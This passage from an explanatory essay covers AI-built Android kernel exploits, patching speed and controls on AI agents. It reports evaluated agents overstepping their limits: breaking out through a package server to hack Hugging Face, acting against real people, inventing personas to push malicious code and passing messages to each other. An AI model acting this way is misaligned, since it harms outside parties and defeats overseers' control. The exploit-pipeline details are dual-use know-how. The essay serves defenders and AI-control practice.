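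Keeping the whole program private gives much better protection. If the software runs only on the company's own servers, an attacker has no copy to practise on and must run every experiment on the live system. The protection lasts until somebody steals a copy, and it doesn't cover the public components that most services contain.

The rules that security products use to spot intruders deserve the same suspicion. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an essay by the security company TrustedSec, warns that attackers can now study a product's rules, thresholds and exceptions together. It advises defenders to choose controls that still work against an attacker who has read all three.

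### Seventeen exploits for patched Android bugs

Linux fixes reach Android phones slowly because each one has to pass into Google's Android version of the kernel and then into the phone maker's own build before owners can install it. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested whether an AI agent could use the public fix to attack phones that hadn't yet received it.

The researchers began with every Linux flaw from January 2024 to September 2026 that had a public identifier. A simple filter removed flaws in code that ordinary apps cannot reach, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the remaining work.

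| Stage | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| Published Linux flaws | 10,301 |
| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| May corrupt or reveal memory | 612 |
| Apparently reachable in a recent Android kernel | 152 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Turned into a verified exploit | 17 |

For each of the 152 candidates, an agent received the public fix and the kernel's source code, but no web access or advice about exploitation. Shehada and Qian capped each experiment at $1,250. The finished exploit had to be an ordinary app that took over a freshly started virtual phone and read a secret there, and the agent could not see this phone. Android's production defences were on, including KASLR, CFI, the app sandbox and a system-call filter. A separate AI reviewer confirmed that all 17 exploits used the intended flaw.

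The median successful exploit took 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321. Including all screening and failed attempts, the 17 exploits cost $28,770, or $1,692 each. That average is within the benchmark range of $1,390 to $1,750 for exploits that worked against common defences, although the targets and methods were quite different.

The agents might have done better with more money. Of the 21 flaws they triggered but did not exploit, they ran out of budget on 16 and concluded that the other five gave them no way to take over the phone. People had already published exploits for ten of the 38 flaws. Without being able to look anything up, the agents exploited seven of those ten and ran out of money on the other three, so their failure to exploit a flaw is weak evidence that it is safe. Their other ten exploits were for flaws with no published exploit, so the model cannot have remembered all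 17.

Most of the exploits were also reliable, with a median success rate of 90% over ten trials each. Adapting them to other kernel versions worked in all 34 cases. The median cost was about $12 for a newer version on the same branch and $33 for a neighbouring branch. The variety of Android versions once made an attacker's work harder, but at these prices it provides little protection.

Shehada and Qian then tried nine of the exploits on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones running unpatched software. Twelve of the 14 trials succeeded, and each exploit worked on at least one phone. Both failures involved the same flaw, which depends on timing that differed on the Pixel 9.

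Fixes took far longer to reach phones than exploits took to write. The median delay between the Linux fix and the first Pixel update containing it was 181 days. That median covers only eight combinations of flaw and phone, but it excludes nine more that were still unpatched when the study ended, after a median of at least 154 days. The fixes that reached Google's Android kernel branches did so in a median of 21.5 days, so most of the delay came between those branches and the phones.

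Installing every update did not solve this. In one case Google had a fixed kernel branch ready on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still on an older branch 76 days later, after three firmware releases and two kernel updates. Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Android's monthly security bulletins, so a company that used the bulletins to set its priorities would have missed the other 14.

These exploits start from an app the victim has already installed, so an attacker would still need a way to get it onto the phone. Shehada and Qian also do not list memory tagging among the defences, and they tested phones from only one manufacturer. Within those limits, the study is the clearest evidence that defenders can no longer treat the weeks after a fix as safe. It used a publicly available model and worked from fixes that anyone can read.

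### How soon attackers exploit published flaws

Records of real attacks show a less dramatic change so far. Three security companies publish figures on how soon flaws are exploited after publication, each using a different measure. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports the average for flaws tracked by Google's security business Mandiant, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the averages for earlier years. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts the days until the US agency CISA lists a flaw as exploited. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, uses a larger list kept by the company VulnCheck.

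| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Mean time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to VulnCheck's list | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

Mandiant's average is negative because attackers often exploited flaws before a patch existed. VulnCheck's median is much longer partly because its list includes flaws that attackers first exploited months or years after publication. All three figures are falling, but none of them measures how quickly an attacker could write an exploit if they set out to.

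Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 23% on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. Faster patching would have done little against those attacks, but it could have helped with the other 77%. Attackers exploited around 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in earlier years, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, and attackers had used only 14 of them. He concludes that the effect of AI on real attacks has been "real but modest".

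That reading was fair in June but is a poor basis for planning now, because the figures describe attackers before the strongest tools had spread, and evidence of exploitation often appears long after the attack. A defender deciding how fast to patch should give more weight to the hours measured in the laboratory, since those tests required neither rare skills nor much money.

### Controls that limit live attempts

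Fast patching cannot help with a flaw that has no patch, so defenders also need controls that act during an attack. AI agents weaken these controls much less than they weaken patching.

Account lockout is the simplest example. Suppose an account has a random six-digit PIN and locks after five wrong guesses. An attacker has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting in, and a thousand AI agents working on the account get no more guesses than one person. A rate limit similarly caps the number of tries per hour. Crash monitoring can turn each failed exploit into a warning, if somebody acts on it.

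Phishing-resistant login removes the secret that a victim might give away. The user's phone or security key holds a cryptographic key for each website and uses it only with that site's real address. A fake login page has a different address, so even a convincing email does not get the attacker a working login. TrustedSec contrasts this with training staff to spot suspicious messages, which becomes less useful as attackers' writing improves.

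Separating a network into parts limits what intruders can reach from the first machine they compromise. If there is no route from an office laptop to the payroll server, more attempts from the laptop will not create one. Like removing an interface from a sandbox, this also protects against flaws in the payroll server that nobody has found.

Intrusion detection looks for actions that an attacker has to take on the real system, such as scanning for other machines or logging in at odd hours. An agent can plan indefinitely without being noticed, but each action it takes on the network risks detection. Cheaper labour does not reduce the loss from detection in the earlier formula for expected cost.

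Attackers get around all of these. Kutscher describes groups that call a company's help desk to get past its login checks, or steal the tokens that keep a user logged in. Voice phishing began 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, compared with 6% for email phishing. A company that introduces phishing-resistant login therefore also has to protect the procedure for people who have lost their key.

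Uneven enforcement may be the larger weakness. TrustedSec argues that almost no organisation has one consistent barrier. Most have overlapping products accumulated over years, with exceptions for old systems and controls left set to log violations without blocking them. Agents can search persistently for these gaps. A rule that applies to 98% of a company's accounts may offer much less than 98% of the protection if an agent can find the other 2%.

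### Where cheap labour does buy more tries

An attacker who will accept any account can spread guesses across many of them. Five guesses at each of 100,000 accounts give about a 39% chance of opening at least one. If the count of wrong guesses resets every day, the attacker can make four guesses a day on each account without locking any, and open one every two or three days on average. This would produce some 400,000 wrong guesses a day, which the service could easily detect by counting failures across all accounts but could easily miss if it only checks each account separately.

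Attackers could automate PIN guessing long before AI agents existed. Agents can also automate attacks that need some thought, such as studying a company's systems and choosing a way in. Chauvin expects this to hurt poorly defended organisations that attackers used to ignore in favour of more profitable targets. *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that in a laboratory test by the Dutch cybersecurity agency, an AI tool took over an outdated source-code server in 35 minutes, for €2.

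Suppose a careful attempt on one small company has a 2% chance of success, and the company always notices a failure. An attacker who tries 1,000 such companies can expect to get into 20. That was hardly worthwhile when each attempt took a skilled person a week, but it is worthwhile when each costs a few euros. Detection at one company also does little to protect the other 999 unless that company shares what it saw. If it does, the others can block the same tool or fix the same flaw, which can stop many later attempts.

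Cheap labour also lets attackers work slowly. An alarm that goes off at 100 failed connections an hour will miss an attacker who makes two, and an agent can continue at that pace for months at almost no cost. Some human intruders already work slowly. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went unnoticed for 122 days. Attackers using the BRICKSTORM tool stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they could no longer find out how such an intruder got in. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer.

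### A rise in familiar attacks

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attackers had combined security-testing software with cheap open models, or with commercial models, using access bought from illegal resellers. The agency found that the tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

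The AI-run ransomware attack JADEPUFFER began at an exposed system whose owner had not installed an available fix (Mishcon de Reya, *JADEPUFFER*).

The finding supports the case for ordinary controls, with two reservations. First, the NCSC noted that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and quieter attacks would be less likely to appear in its evidence. It also expects that future tools may be stealthier. Second, "good practice" means applying the controls everywhere and keeping them working, and the victims had presumably failed to do this for reasons such as cost and old equipment.

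Detection also has to lead to a response in time. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and in 48% of cases the victim first heard about the intrusion from somebody else. Criminals who break in and pass the access to another group now take a median of 22 seconds to hand it over, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. Hiring help may also be difficult, since *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some firms cannot keep up with the rise in attacks.

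A defender whose alerts wait overnight for a person should therefore automate the first response, such as locking an account or disconnecting a machine. The NCSC's David Chismon has warned that defensive systems run entirely by AI are not yet mature enough to rely on. Simple fixed rules are more predictable, but an attacker may trigger them to disrupt the business.

### Patching fast without breaking things

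On 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, the NCSC urged organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A CISA directive that Garrity describes already requires American federal agencies to fix some flaws within three days. Schedules like these leave little time for testing, and a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

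A rough calculation can show when to install an update without testing it first. Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $5 million, and an update has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage. Testing can then save at most $10,000 on average. If an unpatched internet-facing server has a 1% chance per day of allowing such an attack, each day of testing costs $50,000 in expected losses, so the company should install the update at once. For an internal machine with a 0.01% chance per day, a week of testing costs only $3,500 and is probably worthwhile. If AI agents make an attack through that machine ten times as likely, a week of testing costs $35,000, but a one-day test, at $5,000, may still make sense.

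The company can also reduce the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first and on the rest some hours later, and by keeping a tested way to undo it. If the flaw is in a feature the company can do without for a day, it can switch the feature off while it tests the update. Mitigations that only slow attackers down can also give the company time to test. A defence that delays an exploit by two days is valuable to an organisation that patches in one day, but nearly worthless to one that takes six months.

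Software makers can make some patching decisions for their users. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used AI agents to find flaws in WordPress that let anybody on the internet take over a standard site. TrustedSec reports that WordPress responded by forcing automatic updates. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from roughly monthly to roughly weekly, which shortens the time between a fix becoming public and its release to users.

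Nobody can treat a thousand kernel fixes a month as emergencies, and severity ratings don't reliably show which ones matter. Cheap labour helps the defender sort them. Shehada and Qian spent about $1,160 to narrow more than 10,000 Linux flaws to 152 candidates, and less than $30,000 in total to reach the 17 exploits. A phone maker could run the same process on every new fix and send customers the fixes for dangerous flaws first.

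Many industrial controllers, medical devices and household gadgets receive updates rarely or not at all, and their owners often can't replace them soon. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, Chichester, an NCSC official, says that "we can't patch everything" and that the design of the whole system will matter more as a result. The owner of such a device should assume that a working exploit exists for every published flaw and decide what else on the network can reach the device.

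## Judging the limits placed on AI agents

The owner of a device that no longer gets updates has to assume that somebody can take it over. Companies that run AI agents have begun to make a similar assumption about the agents. AI control means limiting and monitoring an AI system so that it stays safe even if it works against its operators. It does not depend on the system having been trained to behave well, which nobody can yet guarantee.

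*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes limiting what AI agents can do as current best practice, even where nobody is attacking the system, because models behave unpredictably. A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists the usual limits, including restricted access to networks and files, human approval before a model runs code, and a cap on how long it works alone. The Forum argues that these limits keep the possible harm small even if other safeguards fail, but this is true only if the agent can't get around them.

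### What each limit assumes

The five ways a mitigation can hinder an attacker also apply to agents. In practice, an operator can rely on the agent not putting in the effort, on somebody noticing its attempts, or on the agent lacking something it needs to get past a limit.

The weakest of these limits rely on the effort needed to get around them. They assume that an agent won't explore internal services, find passwords left in old configuration files, or reword commands to get past filters that block certain words. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, found that unwanted actions succeeded in 79.6% of runs with no defence, in 66.9% with a filter on the wording of commands, and in 0.8% when the operating system enforced the limits and a second layer tracked where data had come from.

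Relying on detection holds up better, provided somebody recognises an attempt and stops the agent in time.

The strongest limits withhold what an agent would need to take a forbidden action, such as a password or a network route. These are what the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls deterministic controls, and it recommends placing them outside the agent's reasoning, where nothing the agent reads can change them. Probabilistic controls, such as classifiers meant to recognise an attack, only make the attack less likely to succeed.

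Even so, software usually enforces the absence of a route, and that software can have flaws. The operator may also have overlooked another service that has the route, and the agent needs only one such flaw or service to get around the limit.

A cap on outgoing data loses less of its effectiveness when attacker effort is nearly free, but it protects large amounts of data far better than small ones. Suppose the weights of a model (the numbers that make it up) take one terabyte, and the operator lets one gigabyte a day leave the system. Copying the weights out would take about 1,000 days, however hard the agent worked. A password is a few dozen bytes long, so the same cap does nothing to protect it. The operator also has to apply the cap to all agents combined. If each of 100 agents has its own one-gigabyte allowance, together they could copy the weights out in ten days.

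### An open network in a British test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents had open internet access to download tools. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, and had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone.

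In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to argue for the change. The project's maintainer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

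None of the agents tried to break out of the virtual machines. This is weak evidence that the machines were secure, because the agents could already reach the outside world. The activity began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

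UK AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access. It is also giving these tests the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had, and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. UK AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It says that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

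Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own a few days earlier. An outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake, and the models used it to get into real systems. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, keep the keys for using the model outside the sandbox, and check the set-up before every evaluation. For its own tests, it has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

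### One shared server at OpenAI

OpenAI's limits were stricter. Its agents ran in separate containers, and the agents involved in the incident had no direct internet access. They could install software only from an internal server that held copies of packages. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this server could itself reach the internet to fetch packages. Many of the agents also shared one credential for it.

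The agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and used it to get online. They had no credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but they found some that its users had accidentally published. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems while looking for answers to ExploitGym tasks. Their lack of credentials had therefore protected Hugging Face only while they had no network route to it. Agents that were supposed to work separately also left messages for one another on the server, so a discovery in one run could help many others.

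OpenAI had several chances to stop this, as the technical report by OpenAI shows:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
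| 5 July | An alert after the package server failed | Took the server offline, blocked the known flaw and began removing the shared credential |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the evaluations, and linked them to the break-in the next day |

The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw on 8 July. Fixing the earlier flaw therefore gained OpenAI about a day, because the agents could still reach the server and it still had a route to the internet.

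The June alert may have been easy to dismiss because hacking is expected in an evaluation of hacking ability. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

It has since removed the package server from that research environment. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines, and two independent layers limit what it can reach on the network. Outgoing connections can go only to approved destinations, and separate systems monitor for unusual traffic volumes or other signs of data leaving. If these controls don't share a weakness, they are better than another bug fix because an agent would have to defeat several of them at once.

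OpenAI also changed how it handles the most severe alerts, which now page staff at any hour. Staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

The company believes its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had already improved its detection of this kind of behaviour when it made this claim.

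### Records that nobody reads

Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists auditability and interruptibility as separate principles for managing agents, and Anthropic's three incidents support that separation. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts only on 23 July, the same day it stopped all its cyber evaluations. The evidence had been available for about three months by then, but it protected nobody while it went unreviewed.

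People can read only a tiny share of what agents do. In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic described automated monitors that covered most agent work inside the company and passed the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. The monitors did not cover most evaluations, where the incidents happened.

Other safeguards can have the same kind of gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic disclosed the gap in an August 2026 risk report, where it also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low".

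Outsiders usually can't tell which safeguards a company has switched on, or where. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tried to change this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning.

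### How an agent differs from an outside attacker

An outside attacker buys their own computing power, practises on their own copy of the software, and decides when to stop. An AI agent depends on its operator for all three. It has little chance to practise unseen because it works on machines that the operator can record. The operator can also limit its effort directly. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the unauthorised message exchange.

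The operator also chooses the task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to look for a way around its limits, and Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task is possible. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may be wrong.

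In early experiments at OpenAI, the instructions and surrounding software used in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. AI control can't rely on this reduction, because it has to work even when an agent ignores its instructions. But clear instructions take almost no effort to add, and fewer violations would leave staff with fewer alerts to investigate.

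In other ways the operator is worse off. A criminal who sets off an alarm may lose a valuable exploit or go to prison, whereas an agent loses at most its current run, and the operator may start another with the same task. Developers run evaluations many thousands of times. If an agent breaks out in one run in 1,000, the chance of at least one breakout in 5,000 independent runs is over 99%.

The largest difference is that the operator has given the agent access and wants it to do something useful. The industry group CoSAI describes an agent with legitimate access to a gym's booking system that cancelled a reservation it should not have changed. A sandbox could not have prevented this, because the agent stayed within the system it was allowed to use. Its permission covered the type of action but did not specify whose reservations it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a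 particular person, action and resource, and never letting an agent pass on more authority than it has.

An outsider may also be able to use the agent's access by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. An email assistant could be made to leak private mail this way if it can read messages from strangers, see private mail and send messages. Taking away any one of these abilities blocks the leak, for example by letting the assistant write only to approved addresses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such restrictions also make agents less useful.

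Asking a person to approve risky actions preserves more of the agent's usefulness, but it works only if the person reads the requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users who click through them may create an illusion of oversight. Another option is to grant each permission for a single task and withdraw it afterwards. That suits occasional work, but if an agent updates someone's calendar from their email every morning, having to approve its access each time would remove much of the reason for having it.
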